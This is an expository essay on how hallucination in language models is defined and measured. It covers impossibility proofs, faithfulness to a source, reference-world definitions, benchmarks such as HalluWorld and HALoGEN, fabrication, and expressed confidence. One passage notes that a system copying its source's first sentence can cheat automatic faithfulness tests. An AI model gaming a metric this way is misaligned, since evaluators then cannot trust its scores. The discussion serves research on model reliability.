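A standard kind of example uses programs that receive their own text as input. Some of them print 0 and stop, some print 1 and stop, and the rest do something else. Suppose that a program S always stops, correctly says "0" or "1" for every program of the first two kinds, and may abstain on the rest. Now build a program d that runs S on whatever text it receives. It prints 1 if S says "0", and it prints 0 in every other case, including when S abstains. Then run d on its own text:

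- If d prints 1, S must have said "0" about d, which is wrong.
- If d prints 0, S must have said "1" or abstained, although the correct answer was "0".

So S cannot exist. Every question here has a safe reply, which is the right answer if the program prints 0 or 1 and an abstention otherwise. But no program can always find that reply, so there is no universal answer in the computable sense that the proof uses.

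Imamura applies this kind of result to consistent mathematical theories that contain enough arithmetic and whose axioms a program can recognise. For any such theory, no program that always stops can answer "yes" to every sentence the theory proves and "no" to every sentence it refutes, even if the program may abstain on all the others.

If a theory proves or refutes a sentence, a program that is allowed to run forever can find out which by searching for a proof and a refutation at the same time. The search never ends on a sentence that the theory does not settle, so the problem for a system that must always reply is knowing when to give up. This problem does not arise in a decidable theory such as Presburger arithmetic.

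### How infinitely many errors can be rare

These results are about whether errors exist, not how often a user would meet one. Suzuki and colleagues define a model's hallucination probability as the chance that h(S) is not in F(S), where S is a random question drawn from a probability distribution over all strings. Their Theorem 21 states that one training procedure can make this probability as small as one likes, for every distribution and every acceptable-output map without empty sets, computable or not. For any positive ε and δ, enough training examples bring the hallucination probability below ε with probability at least 1 − δ over the random choice of training sample.

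The theorem assumes that the training questions are independent draws from the same distribution as the questions the model will face later, and that every training answer is acceptable. Suzuki and colleagues note that the second assumption is stronger than necessary. It is enough that the most frequent answer to each question in the data is acceptable.

The theorem's proof uses a procedure called RoteMemorizer, which stores every question in the training data with its answer. It returns the stored answer to any stored question and an empty string to any other. The proof also uses a cut-off length beyond which questions are rare. There are only finitely many strings up to that length, so a large enough sample will include all of them except some too rare to matter.

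This model is almost the same as the one that never guesses. If it returned "I don't know" instead of an empty string, it would hallucinate rarely or never, depending on whether "I don't know" is in F(s).

Let k be the number of symbols in the alphabet, n the cut-off length, and q an upper limit on the share of questions longer than n, which must be less than half of ε and half of δ. The proof uses about (kⁿ⁺¹ / q) × ln(kⁿ⁺¹ / 2q) examples, where ln is the natural logarithm. With 26 letters and a space, a cut-off of 20 characters, ε and δ both at 1%, and q at 0.4%, this comes to about 2 × 10³⁴ examples. Large language models train on trillions of tokens, fewer by a factor of more than 10²⁰. Bowen Xu argues that real inputs have a limited length, so a model could in theory see all of them and avoid every error. But seeing them all would also take far more data than models train on.

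A better procedure would not help unless it assumed something about language. Suppose there are N equally likely questions with unrelated answers, and the training data contain at most N/2 examples. At least half the questions are then missing. With infinitely many possible answers, a guess on a missing question has almost no chance of being right in the worst case, so the model is wrong at least about half the time. Suzuki and colleagues use this argument in Theorem 29 to show that the amount of data needed must grow exponentially with question length. (As stated, the theorem covers twice as many examples as its proof does.) They also show that if nothing is known about question length, no number of examples fixed in advance is enough for every distribution.

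Some real questions are more likely than others, and their answers are related. Suzuki and colleagues say that their figures are not an estimate of what practical models need. They assume nothing about grammar or meaning because they want their result to hold under conditions as general as those of the impossibility theorems.

Theorems 8 and 21 can both be true of the same map. Number the questions from s₀ and suppose that s₀ comes up half the time, s₁ a quarter of the time, s₂ an eighth, and so on. A model that is wrong on s₂₀ and every later question gets only twenty questions right and infinitely many wrong, but the chance that a user asks one it gets wrong is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. In the proof of Theorem 8, each model is likewise wrong on every question from some point in the list onwards. More training can move that point further along, so the total probability of the errors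 can shrink towards zero even though there are always infinitely many of them.

Suzuki and colleagues conclude that if hallucination is a practical problem, the cause must be the data or the algorithm, not the inevitability that diagonal arguments prove. They are right that infinitely many errors do not imply any minimum error rate. Blaming the data is less helpful, because "not enough data" includes cases where nobody could ever collect enough. They acknowledge this by saying that the right combination of data and algorithm exists whether or not anyone could realistically prepare it.

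Suzuki and colleagues also argue that small probabilities of error are acceptable in practice, and compare the situation to data compression. Claude Shannon's source coding theorem shows that a code can shorten long messages by covering only a small set of typical ones. The omitted messages may far outnumber the typical ones, but together they almost never occur, and engineers accept the risk. Suzuki and colleagues grant that this depends on the application, since an error rate that is fine for film trivia may be too high for drug doses.

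Bowen Xu accepts their result only for a closed setting, where later questions resemble the training data, and he argues that a general-purpose system does not work in one. The theorem depends heavily on this assumption, even if the answers never change. A model that has memorised the answers to last year's questions will do well as long as people keep asking them. If a new disease appears, questions about it may have made up one in a million of the training examples, or none at all, and the theorem sets no limit on how many of them the model gets wrong.

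## The case for judging truth against a source or reference

If a disease first appears after a model is trained, the training data contains nothing about it. The model can still summarise a medical report on the disease when a user puts the report in the prompt, and a reader can check the summary against the report without being a doctor. Researchers on translation and summarisation first used "hallucination" to mean output that fails this check.

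### From translation to summaries

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) traces the word "hallucination" to computer vision, where it described programs that usefully fill in detail, for example when they sharpen a low-resolution picture. In language processing, it came to mean a fault. *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018) applied it to translations "completely untethered from the source material". *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021) describes two common types, detached output and oscillatory output, which repeats itself. A detached translation can be fluent and even true, but it is still a hallucination because the original text means something else.

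Summarisation had a similar problem. *Faithful to the Original* (2017) reported 80% fewer "fake summaries" from a model given both the source sentence and a list of facts extracted from it. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) then defined a summary as hallucinated if it contains any stretch of words that the document does not support. The definition allows paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the document. Ji and colleagues adopt it for summaries.

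Maynez and colleagues also divided hallucinations by where their material comes from. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material from the document, and an extrinsic one adds material from elsewhere. Ji and colleagues use the same two terms for how a statement relates logically to the source. Their intrinsic hallucinations contradict the source, and their extrinsic ones are neither supported nor contradicted by it.

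The two versions can classify the same phrase differently. One system summarised an article about the 2016 election for mayor of London and called the candidate Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor". Maynez and colleagues count the phrase as intrinsic because Khan and the office of mayor both appear in the article. But the article doesn't establish whether Khan had been mayor before, so the phrase is extrinsic under the logical definition. Maynez and colleagues even allow an intrinsic hallucination to be true, as when a journalist writes "President Obama" about an article that mentions Obama and the office of President without connecting them.

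"On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization" (Maynez et al., 2020) tested four summarisation systems on 500 BBC articles. Three annotators marked the unsupported words in each one-sentence summary, and a summary counted as hallucinated if all three had marked at least one word. By this measure, between 73.1% and 79.3% of each system's summaries contained a hallucination, as did 76.9% of the summaries written by BBC journalists. The journalists' summaries are the opening sentences of the articles and often include facts that the rest of the article does not repeat, so this definition clearly does not measure how often the journalists were wrong.

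The annotators then checked the hallucinated system summaries against the article, Wikipedia and Google. For the best system, 73.1% of summaries were unsupported by the article, and all three annotators confirmed that 7.8% of summaries were unsupported but true. The journalists' summaries were presumably true, so nobody checked them. Lack of support was therefore a good sign of falsehood in the systems' summaries, but not in the journalists'. All four systems are much weaker than current models, so the figures are mainly useful for showing how the definition works.

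Maynez and colleagues accept hallucinations that improve a summary and agree with both the document and background knowledge. Ji and colleagues note that tolerance for hallucination depends on the task and is higher for casual conversation, where a system should also be engaging, than for summaries.

### Faithful statements and true statements

A statement is faithful if a given source supports it, whether or not the source is right, and factual if it agrees with the facts. Some researchers use "factual" to mean agreeing with the source, but Ji and colleagues distinguish the two because a statement can have either property without the other.

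Suppose a model has to summarise this sentence: "The Titanic sank in April 1912 on its way to Boston." The ship was really going to New York.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | "The Titanic sank in 1912." | "The Titanic was sailing to Boston." |
| **Unfaithful** | "The Titanic hit an iceberg." | "The Titanic sank in 1915." |

The faithful but false statement is possible only because the source contains an error, since whatever follows from true statements is true. "The Titanic was sailing to New York" would be another unfaithful but true statement. Ji and colleagues would call it an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the source, even though it corrects the source's error.

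An unfaithful statement can also be harmful because it is true. Language models sometimes reproduce private details from their training data, such as a person's email address. Ji and colleagues classify this as hallucination because the address does not appear in the source, although it may be accurate.

The ground-truth function f of Xu and colleagues gives each output only one verdict, so it cannot represent both distinctions. One can choose f to contain either the answers that agree with the source or the answers that agree with the world, and these choices give different functions for the question of where the Titanic was going.

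### What follows from a source

Van Deemter (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, bases a definition of support on logical consequence. He begins with programs that turn structured data into sentences. The data might record that x is a restaurant with Italian food and low prices. Ideally, the sentence follows from the data and the data follow from the sentence. The program has added something if the sentence does not follow from the data, and omitted something if the data do not follow from the sentence.

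| Case | Does the output follow from the data? | Do the data follow from the output? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well matched | Yes | Yes | "x is an affordable Italian restaurant" |
| Too weak | Yes | No | "x is an Italian restaurant" |
| Too strong | No | Yes | "x is an affordable veggie Italian restaurant" |
| Independent | No | No | "x is a veggie restaurant" |
| Contradictory | No, and its negation does | No | "x is an affordable Norwegian restaurant" |

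Van Deemter uses these cases to find gaps in earlier schemes. Ji and colleagues have no category for omission. They also class both the "too strong" and "independent" examples as extrinsic hallucinations, although the first keeps everything in the data and the second omits the cuisine and the price. A 2020 scheme by Ondřej Dušek and Zdeněk Kasner includes omission, but it gives the veggie restaurant and the Norwegian restaurant the same labels, although only the Norwegian one contradicts the data.

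Omissions can mislead as badly as inventions. If a weather forecast leaves out a hurricane, its listeners will assume that no hurricane is coming. Van Deemter also cites a man who boasts of his permanent job without mentioning that the company is nearly bankrupt. Checking each sentence against the source would find no error in either case.

Van Deemter lists several limits of his own scheme. It is unclear whether "It's a warm day" follows from a temperature above 22 degrees. A literal reading of "wall-to-wall sunshine" would count the walls as a hallucination. "The cat is on the mat" falls into the same category as the veggie restaurant example, because logical independence does not depend on topic. In a pilot study on advertisements, annotators could ignore phrases such as "amazing atmosphere", since nobody could easily prove them false in court. He points out that this tests whether the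 text is likely to be true instead of whether it follows from the data.

The restaurant examples also depend on background knowledge. "Affordable" follows from low prices only if we assume that low prices are affordable, and "Norwegian" contradicts "Italian" only if no restaurant is both. Neither assumption is in the data. Similarly, "President Obama" follows from the BBC article if we add one well-known fact. Anyone who judges faithfulness has to decide how much background knowledge to allow, and with enough of it, any true statement follows from any source.

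### Reference worlds and conflict policies

Liu and colleagues propose that everyone who measures hallucination should state such decisions openly. Their paper, first released in December 2025 and revised in June 2026, defines hallucination with four components:

- The reference world W is the body of facts against which we judge claims. Formally, it consists of a set of possible states, a set of possible histories and the rules that say which combinations are allowed. In chess, these are the positions, the moves so far and the rules of the game.
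- The view function V selects the part of W that is relevant to an input x and that the model can see.
- The conflict policy P settles which source prevails when sources disagree.
- The truth function T assigns one of three values, true, false or unknown, to each claim c that the output makes.

An output is a hallucination if T assigns "false" to at least one of its claims, even if the model never saw the relevant facts. In one of the paper's examples, a model without access to any documents names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. Jon Fosse won, so the answer is a hallucination.

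The conflict policy settles the Sherlock Holmes example. The model's reply that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address contains two claims. The table also includes the claim a model would make if it repeated the passage.

| Claim | If the passage prevails | If facts about the real world prevail |
|---|---|---|
| Holmes is a fictional character | Unknown | True |
| Holmes has no real address | False | True |
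| Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street | True | False |

If the passage prevails, the model's reply is a hallucination and repeating the passage is not. If the real world prevails, it is the other way round. (The first claim is unknown under the first policy only if the passage is the whole reference world. If general knowledge can fill the gaps, it is true.)

Both answers could be right, because Holmes lives in Baker Street in the stories and nowhere in reality. If the claims are worded that way, the sources do not conflict and the policy is not needed. The result therefore also depends on how the evaluator divides an answer into claims, which Liu and colleagues leave to the test designer.

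The ground-truth function of Xu and colleagues is a special case of this scheme. Let the reference world be the fixed list of pairs (s, f(s)), and read an output t on input s as the claim "the correct output for s is t". This claim is true if t = f(s) and false otherwise. It is never unknown, because f has a value for every input, and with only one source, no conflict can arise. An acceptable-output map F works the same way, except that the claim is true if t is in F(s).

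Normally, someone who says "I don't know" makes no claim about when the Titanic sank, so there is nothing for T to mark as false. To reach the verdict of Xu and colleagues, we have to read the answer as a claim that the correct output is the string "I don't know", which is not what people mean when they say it. The formal definition therefore treats abstention harshly because of how it turns outputs into claims, not because the truth is fixed.

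### Does the definition unify the others?

Liu and colleagues say that their definition includes the earlier ones. An example from Maynez and colleagues tests this. A journalist's summary of an article about the London election includes the year, 2016, which is correct but not in the article. Maynez and colleagues count it as an extrinsic hallucination. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, the claim about the year is unknown if the article is the reference world and true if the reference world includes general knowledge. It is false in neither case, so it is not a hallucination.

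In that experiment, 63.3% to 71.5% of summaries contained extrinsic hallucinations, depending on the system, and fewer than 20% contained intrinsic ones. If the article is the reference world and unknown claims do not count as hallucinations, the definition probably excludes most of those Maynez and colleagues measured, including inventions that are false in reality.

In their summary example, Liu and colleagues add the rule that the source is a "complete and authoritative description of the events". They apply it only to claims that the source contradicts, such as the claim that a company beat a forecast it had missed. If we took "complete" literally, any claim missing from the article would be false. Any year a summary gave for the London election would then be false, because the article doesn't give one.

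An evaluator could instead count every unsupported claim as false. This gives the same verdicts as the definition of Maynez and colleagues, but if the source supported neither "The election was in 2016" nor "The election was not in 2016", both would be labeled false. The label would then mean "unsupported" rather than "false". The four components can therefore describe the older definition only if T no longer measures truth. The requirement to state these choices is still useful, because two tests described as measuring hallucination may be based on different choices.

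### Tests built from specified worlds

For most real questions, nobody can write down the complete reference world. In *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026), largely the same group avoids this problem by using small worlds whose whole state a computer knows. The benchmark has three parts:

- In the gridworlds (839 questions), an agent moves through rooms with objects, doors, fires and floods. Some signs in the rooms are wrong, and the conflict policy is that the agent's own observations prevail.
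- In the chess part (350 questions), the program starts from real puzzle positions and usually plays 14 random legal moves, so that the model cannot rely on familiar positions. It then asks, for example, whether a piece is defended.
- In the terminal part (529 questions), the model reads a long record of an AI agent's work on a Linux computer and answers questions about files and commands.

The questions test perception, memory, cause and effect, and combinations of these. The gridworld and terminal parts also test uncertainty, where the right answer may be that the evidence does not settle the question. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers for six of the models. The benchmark counts every wrong answer as a hallucination.

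| Model | Gridworlds, all | Gridworlds, uncertainty | Chess, all | Terminal, all | Terminal, uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | 5.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 5.9 | 23.1 |
| o3 | 6.8 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 10.2 | 23.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 6.4 | 3.4 | 24.7 | 15.7 | 39.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 9.3 | 1.9 | 44.5 | 56.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-4o | 12.6 | 0.5 | 62.9 | 38.4 | 47.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.1 | 5.1 | 62.9 | 51.8 | 53.8 |

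The strongest models rarely misread what they were shown, but they did much worse when they had to predict what would happen next. GPT-5.5 got 25.3% of the gridworld questions about cause and effect wrong. In one gridworld level, Claude Opus 4.6 made more mistakes when a notice board correctly explained the rules (42.0%) than when there was no board (28.4%). With reasoning, GPT-5.5's error rate in chess fell from 48.3% to 0.3%, but Opus 4.6 did slightly worse on the gridworld questions about cause and effect. The comparison between reasoning models and others is uneven, because the reasoning models could write up to about 16,000 tokens before answering and the others only 256.

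The answers are less reliable in the terminal part than in chess and the gridworlds, where a program calculates them from the state of the game. In the terminal part, GPT-5.4 wrote the questions from records of file changes and also rated how answerable they were.

The uncertainty questions go beyond the definition the benchmark is meant to implement. Suppose a model that has not seen inside a room answers that the room contains a red ball. The reference world includes the room's contents, so the answer may be true, but the benchmark still counts it as a hallucination because the model could not have determined it. This is reasonable to test, but it judges the answer by whether the model's view supports it. The older definition for summaries uses a similar standard.

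### Whether unfaithful output is inevitable

A program that returns the first sentence of its source is always faithful. Maynez and colleagues warn that this lets anyone cheat on an automatic test of faithfulness. Let F(D) be the set of all texts that a document D supports. The program's output is in F(D) for every D, so it is a universal answer, and the diagonal proof of the impossibility theorems works only if no universal answer exists.

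When truth is judged against a source document, the proof that every model hallucinates fails because the source is part of the input. The proof depends on choosing a correct answer that contradicts the model's reply, but the document determines which replies are faithful before the model answers. A program that copies the source needs no training and remains faithful even if the document is false or contradicts itself. Unlike a model that always says "I don't know", it also gives the reader information.

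Copying several pieces of a text is less safe than copying one. For *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) asked people to check 1,600 summaries that 16 systems had put together from sentences or fragments of news articles. They found a problem in 30.3% of the summaries. In 1.1%, the copied pieces were falsely connected. One system joined "More than 200 climbers have died" to "to clean up the trash", although the climbers had died trying to reach the top of Mount Everest. In 3.9%, a word such as "he" or "that" referred to the wrong thing. The researchers describe these two kinds of error as not following from the article, and together they affected at most 5% of the summaries. Most of the problems were milder, such as a "he" with no name before it. Copying the first three sentences caused the fewest problems, and copying only the first sentence rules out false connections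 between sentences.

Recognising every faithful output is much harder than producing one. If the source and the output are formulas of first-order logic, checking faithfulness means deciding whether one entails the other. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved independently in 1936 that no program can even decide, for every formula, whether it is true under every interpretation. Any checker for such texts must therefore sometimes give a wrong answer or none.

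But this does not force a model to produce unfaithful output. Every statement that follows from the source has a proof, and a program can list all possible proofs one after another. A program can thus produce every faithful statement, each with a proof that a simple program can check, and never produce an unfaithful one. However, no program can sort every statement into faithful and unfaithful.

An imperfect checker can still be useful. Maynez and colleagues trained a model to estimate whether a summary follows from its article, and used it to choose the best of four candidate summaries. This raised the share of faithful summaries from 26.9%, for the best single system, to 31.5%.

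Users want more than faithfulness from a summary. Suppose we also require completeness, meaning that the whole source must follow from the output. A program that copies the entire source meets this requirement, so completeness alone does not make errors inevitable.

The situation changes if the output must also be as short as possible. Suppose a program could turn every first-order formula into a shortest equivalent formula. All formulas that are true in every case are equivalent to one another, so the program would turn each of them into a formula from the same finite list. Checking its output against that list would decide whether any formula is true in every case, which Church and Turing showed to be impossible. A program also cannot fail on only finitely many sources, because we could add the correct answers for those to it. Every program therefore fails on infinitely many sources, and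 here the truth function is fixed in advance and does not depend on the model. But these failures need not be false or unfaithful, since a program that copies its source fails only when its output is too long.

Requiring summaries to be relevant can bring back the diagonal argument. Van Deemter notes that a summary should follow from its source, but only the most important parts of the source should follow from the summary. Suppose that a summary must be the document's most important sentence, copied exactly. Suppose also that any sentence could be the most important one, and that the choice for one document reveals nothing about the others. For each state of a model, the construction can then pick a new document and make its most important sentence one that the model did not choose. Every model therefore sometimes chooses the wrong sentence under some standard of importance, although all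 its summaries are faithful.

In practice, models become less faithful to a source as they copy less from it. *FEQA* (2020) found that factual errors were more frequent in summary sentences that shared less wording with the source. In *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2021), Dreyer, Liu and colleagues made models reword their sources to different degrees and asked people to judge 10,200 of the resulting summaries. More rewording generally meant more errors, but the rate of increase depended on factors such as the training data. The definition of faithfulness doesn't require this pattern, because a paraphrase can follow from its source just as a copy does.

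## The case for fabrication and not error

A reader who checks an answer against the facts, or a summary against its document, needs only the text that the model produced. On a rival view, hallucination is a particular way of going wrong, and the text alone cannot reveal it, because it depends on how the model arrived at the answer. Consider four answers, each stated without any sign of doubt:

- A user asks for the birthday of a private person whose name appears nowhere in the model's training data. The model replies "14 March", which happens to be right.
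- A user asks whether people use only a tenth of their brains. The model says yes, because many web pages in its training data repeat this myth.
- A user asks for 17 × 24. The model works out 340 + 68 and writes 418 instead of 408.
- A user asks for a paper on a narrow subject. The model gives an author, a title and a journal for an article that nobody wrote.

A fabrication is an assertion made without grounds, whether or not it happens to be true.

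| Answer | Grounds | Error under a truth function? | Fabrication? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birthday guess | None | No | Yes |
| Brain myth | Bad ones | Yes | No |
| Arithmetic slip | A calculation with a mistake in it | Yes | No |
| Invented citation | None | Yes | Yes |

The two verdicts match only on the invented citation. The arithmetic slip is the least clear case, because a model that wrote "418" without calculating would have been guessing.

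### Fabrication as a relation to evidence

To decide whether an output y is an error, one needs only the input s and the truth function, because y is an error if it differs from f(s). Fabrication depends on more. Let a be the claim that an output makes, E the evidence the model had, and c the confidence that the wording expresses, from 0 to 1. Let g(a, E) be the degree to which E supports a, on the same scale. Then

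Fabrication(a, E, c) is true if c > g(a, E) + t,

where t is a small tolerance. The function f does not appear. "I'm only guessing, but perhaps 14 March" is not a fabrication, because its low confidence fits the lack of evidence.

No truth function can identify fabrication, because it leaves out the evidence a model had for its reply. Suppose that one model read a birthday in a biography, another guessed it, and both reply "14 March". A test that receives only the question and the reply must give both models the same verdict, although only the second fabricated. Expressed confidence is less of an obstacle, since doubt shows in the wording and an acceptable-output map could accept hedged answers while rejecting flat ones.

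Faithfulness to a source is the special case in which E is a document in the prompt, where anyone can read it. Without a document, researchers have to decide what else counts as the model's evidence.

### Support in the training data

In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) take the evidence to be the training data and the prompt, and call an output a hallucination if it is inconsistent with either. They treat factuality as a separate matter. According to *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), Augenstein and colleagues had already separated the two in 2024. They reasoned that judging factuality requires an authority outside the model, whereas judging hallucination requires only the evidence the model was supposed to use.

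For Bang and colleagues, a statement is not a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it, even if it is controversial or out of date. By this definition, the birthday guess is a hallucination and the brain myth is not. An awkward consequence is that a model trained on thousands of pages of medical quackery could repeat all of them without hallucinating. The function g could give less weight to unreliable sources, but then somebody has to judge which sources are unreliable, so the definition again depends on an outside authority.

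Their tests also depart from the definition. One uses 5,000 short questions that a language model wrote from Wikipedia pages, which the researchers assume are in the training data of most advanced models. Any wrong answer counts as a hallucination, so Wikipedia serves as the truth function. A model that repeats a myth from elsewhere on the web fails the test, although its answer is not a hallucination under the definition.

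The researchers tested 13 models, all from 2024 or earlier. GPT-4o declined 4% of the questions and answered 45% of the rest incorrectly. The largest Llama 3.1 model declined 57% and answered 27% of the rest incorrectly. Of all the questions, GPT-4o therefore got about 53% right and 43% wrong, while Llama got about 32% right and 12% wrong. Which model did better depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. The scores also do not separate fabrications from mistakes.

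Another of their tasks comes closer to measuring fabrication. It consists of questions about things that do not exist, such as an animal called "Penapis lusitanica" or a Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse. Nobody needs to inspect the training data, because no text could support any detail a model supplies.

### Tracing errors back to their sources

Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALoGEN*, searched large collections of training text for the origin of particular errors. They first collected about 150,000 responses from 14 models to 10,923 prompts in nine tasks, including programming, biographies and summaries. Software split each response into small units, such as one fact or the name of one software package, and checked each unit against a chosen reference. The researchers then sorted samples of the errors into three types:

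- Type A: the training data contained the correct fact, but the model still got it wrong.
- Type B: the training data contained the incorrect fact, or contained it in a context that the model dropped.
- Type C: the training data contained neither.

An error can be both Type A and Type B. The paper's example is Barack Obama's birthplace, since a collection of web pages may include both accurate news reports and conspiracy theories that he was born in Kenya.

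The mix of error types varied by task. When models recommended Python packages that the official index does not list, the researchers often found the same names in training text. The share ranged from 28 of 73 names for OLMo to 21 of 29 for Llama 3 70B. Some names belonged to private code, outdated packages or programs in other languages. When models gave the wrong college for a US senator, the training text often contained the right one, so those errors are Type A.

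The researchers also asked about "famous" meetings between people whose lives did not overlap, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, who died 25 years before Nietzsche was born. They examined 100 invented meetings from each of three models and found that the two names rarely appeared in the same document. The models therefore had hardly any text to repeat. Not all models went along with the question. OLMo described a meeting in 66% of cases, and GPT-4 in practically none. (A language model judged these responses, and it agreed with human checkers on 83% of a sample.)

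When asked for scientific references to support false claims, language models invented many citations. GPT-4 supplied references for 48% of these requests, and on average a third of the titles in those responses matched no paper in the index the researchers used. OLMo supplied references for 95% of the requests, and on average three quarters of the titles had no match.

These results show that errors have different origins, but the types do not correspond to fabrication. An account of Nietzsche's meeting with Watt is invented whichever type it falls under, and it counts as Type A if the training text gave both men's dates, because those dates were enough to rule out the meeting. The birthday guess has no type, since Ravichander and colleagues classify only errors.

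Their evidence about sources is also indirect. Of the models in the package study, only OLMo has public training data, so the researchers searched stand-in collections for the others. Even if a name appears in the text, the model may not have taken it from there, and the model may have been able to infer a fact that the text lacks. Some of the package errors are hardly errors. For example, the list for two Llama models includes "rest_framework", which is the correct name to use in code for a package that the index lists under a different name.

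### False memorisation and false generalisation

Bowen Xu also classifies errors by their origin. Besides rejecting the idea of a single right answer, he objects that Xu and colleagues count every kind of error as hallucination. He excludes errors that arise because the world has changed, which he regards as outdated knowledge, and reserves the word for two other kinds.

Bowen Xu describes Type I hallucination as false memorisation, in which an output contradicts a fact in the training data. He compares it to the Mandela Effect, named after the false memory many people share of Nelson Mandela dying in prison in the 1980s. Type I hallucination is correctable in principle, because the training data contain finitely many facts and further training can adjust the model until it fits them all. Type II is false generalisation, in which the model may adopt a general rule that fits past experience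 but fails on new cases, as when limited observation led people to place the Earth at the centre of the universe. Xu holds that this type is inevitable, since several general rules may fit the same experience.

Type II includes errors that nobody would call fabrication. He mentions Bertrand Russell's turkey, which gets food at the same time every day and still expects it on the day of its slaughter. The turkey is wrong, but it had good evidence and made nothing up. But he describes Type II as failing to give an answer that a person could have inferred. Nobody can infer a stranger's birthday or the title of an unseen paper, so an invented citation fits neither type on a strict reading of his descriptions.

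Bowen Xu's argument that hallucination is inevitable begins with what he calls the open world, in which a system faces unlimited time, space and tasks. He takes Hume's point that past experience guarantees no prediction and adds David Wolpert and William Macready's "no free lunch" theorem, from which he concludes that no way of generalising is better than another without assumptions about future cases.

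Suppose three yes-or-no questions are missing from the training data, so there are eight possible answer keys. A model that answers all three questions matches exactly one key and makes at least one mistake on each of the other seven. Any such model averages one and a half correct answers over the eight keys. Much like Theorem 3 of Xu and colleagues, this shows that every model errs on some possible truths, but not that the actual truth is one of them. Hume's argument has the same limit, because a prediction without a guarantee can still come true every time.

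A premise about probability would repair the argument. If each new question carries at least a 1% chance of error, independently of the others, the chance of answering 1,000 questions without a mistake is at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, and it approaches zero as the number of questions grows. But the chance of error must not shrink too quickly. If it is 1/4 on the first question, 1/9 on the second, 1/16 on the third and so on, the model has an even chance of never making a mistake. Such rapid improvement is implausible in an open world, where new kinds of question keep arriving, so Bowen Xu is probably right in practice. The repaired argument would then show that error is inevitable, and some of the errors will be like the turkey's.

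He also expects little from a second model trained to detect errors, since it would meet cases new to it and sometimes misjudge them. This is a good objection to a detector of falsehoods, which has to be right about the world, whereas a detector of unsupported claims only has to be right about what evidence the first model has.

### Errors stated with confidence

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) defines hallucinations as confident errors, meaning incorrect information given without appropriate qualification. Kim and colleagues recommend a similar definition. The proposal concerns short factual questions with clear answers, put to models that cannot look anything up.

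Yona and colleagues begin their case with the correct answers a model loses by abstaining. A model's confidence scores are well calibrated if they match its accuracy, so that, for example, 60% of the answers scored 0.6 are correct. But well-calibrated scores may not separate right answers from wrong ones. A model that gives every answer a score of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for deciding which answers to withhold. A common measure of separation is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for chance. In the studies they reviewed, the AUROC was usually between 0.70 and 0.85 for realistic factual questions.

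They then simulated 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong, with well-calibrated scores and an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce the error rate from 25% to 5%, the simulated model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would withhold about 28%, and the share falls below 5% only when the AUROC reaches about 0.95.

These figures understate the loss of correct answers, because the 5% is a share of all questions, including those the model declines. After the cut, the model answers about 36% of questions correctly and 5% incorrectly, so about one in eight of its answers is still wrong. Reducing that to one in twenty, with the same score distributions, would mean withholding about 97% of the correct answers.

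Yona and colleagues therefore want models to answer and to express doubt where they have it. They measure a model's internal confidence in a claim A by asking the same question k times:

confidence(A) = 1 − (number of answers that contradict A) / k

The decisiveness of a claim is the probability that a reader would give it from its wording alone. The faithfulness of a response is 1 minus the average gap between decisiveness and the model's confidence over its claims. Here, faithfulness concerns the model's own state instead of a source document.

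If a model says "14 March" in three of ten answers to the birthday question and gives other dates in the rest, its confidence in 14 March is 0.3. If "She was born on 14 March" leads readers to think the date 95% likely, the response scores 1 − (0.95 − 0.3) = 0.35. "Possibly 14 March, but I'm far from sure" might lead them to think it 30% likely, which gives a perfect score. Current models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7 on a version of this measure that weights all confidence levels equally, where 0.5 means that the wording is unrelated to confidence.

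The definition and the measure treat the four answers differently. The birthday guess is true, so it is not a confident error, but it scores badly for faithfulness. The brain myth is a confident error, but it is perfectly faithful if the model gives it every time. Yona and colleagues call such cases "honest mistakes" and say that only more knowledge can remove them.

The measure equates confidence with consistency across runs, which is an imperfect guide to whether the model has evidence for a claim. If a model gives the same invented citation in all ten runs, its confidence is 1, and stating the citation without hedging counts as faithful. Under a definition based on evidence, the citation would still be a fabrication.

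They consider three objections. The first is that work on expressing doubt might take effort away from making models more knowledgeable, but they regard the two aims as complementary. The second is that users may prefer decisive answers. They reply that doubt can be attached to a single date or line of code. Finally, others believe that models contain a hidden representation of truth that better methods could extract, which would make the separation problem temporary. They doubt that such a representation covers rare facts, and they cite the poor performance of existing detectors on new kinds of data.

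### Indifference to truth

If models have no concern for truth, it may seem pointless to ask whether they had grounds for a particular claim. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* summarises an argument by Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) that ChatGPT produces "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech without regard for whether it is true. "Soft" bullshit requires only this indifference, while "hard" bullshit also requires an intention to mislead people about what the speaker is doing. The three argue that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind, because it either has no intentions, and so does not intend to convey truths, or intends only to produce convincing text.

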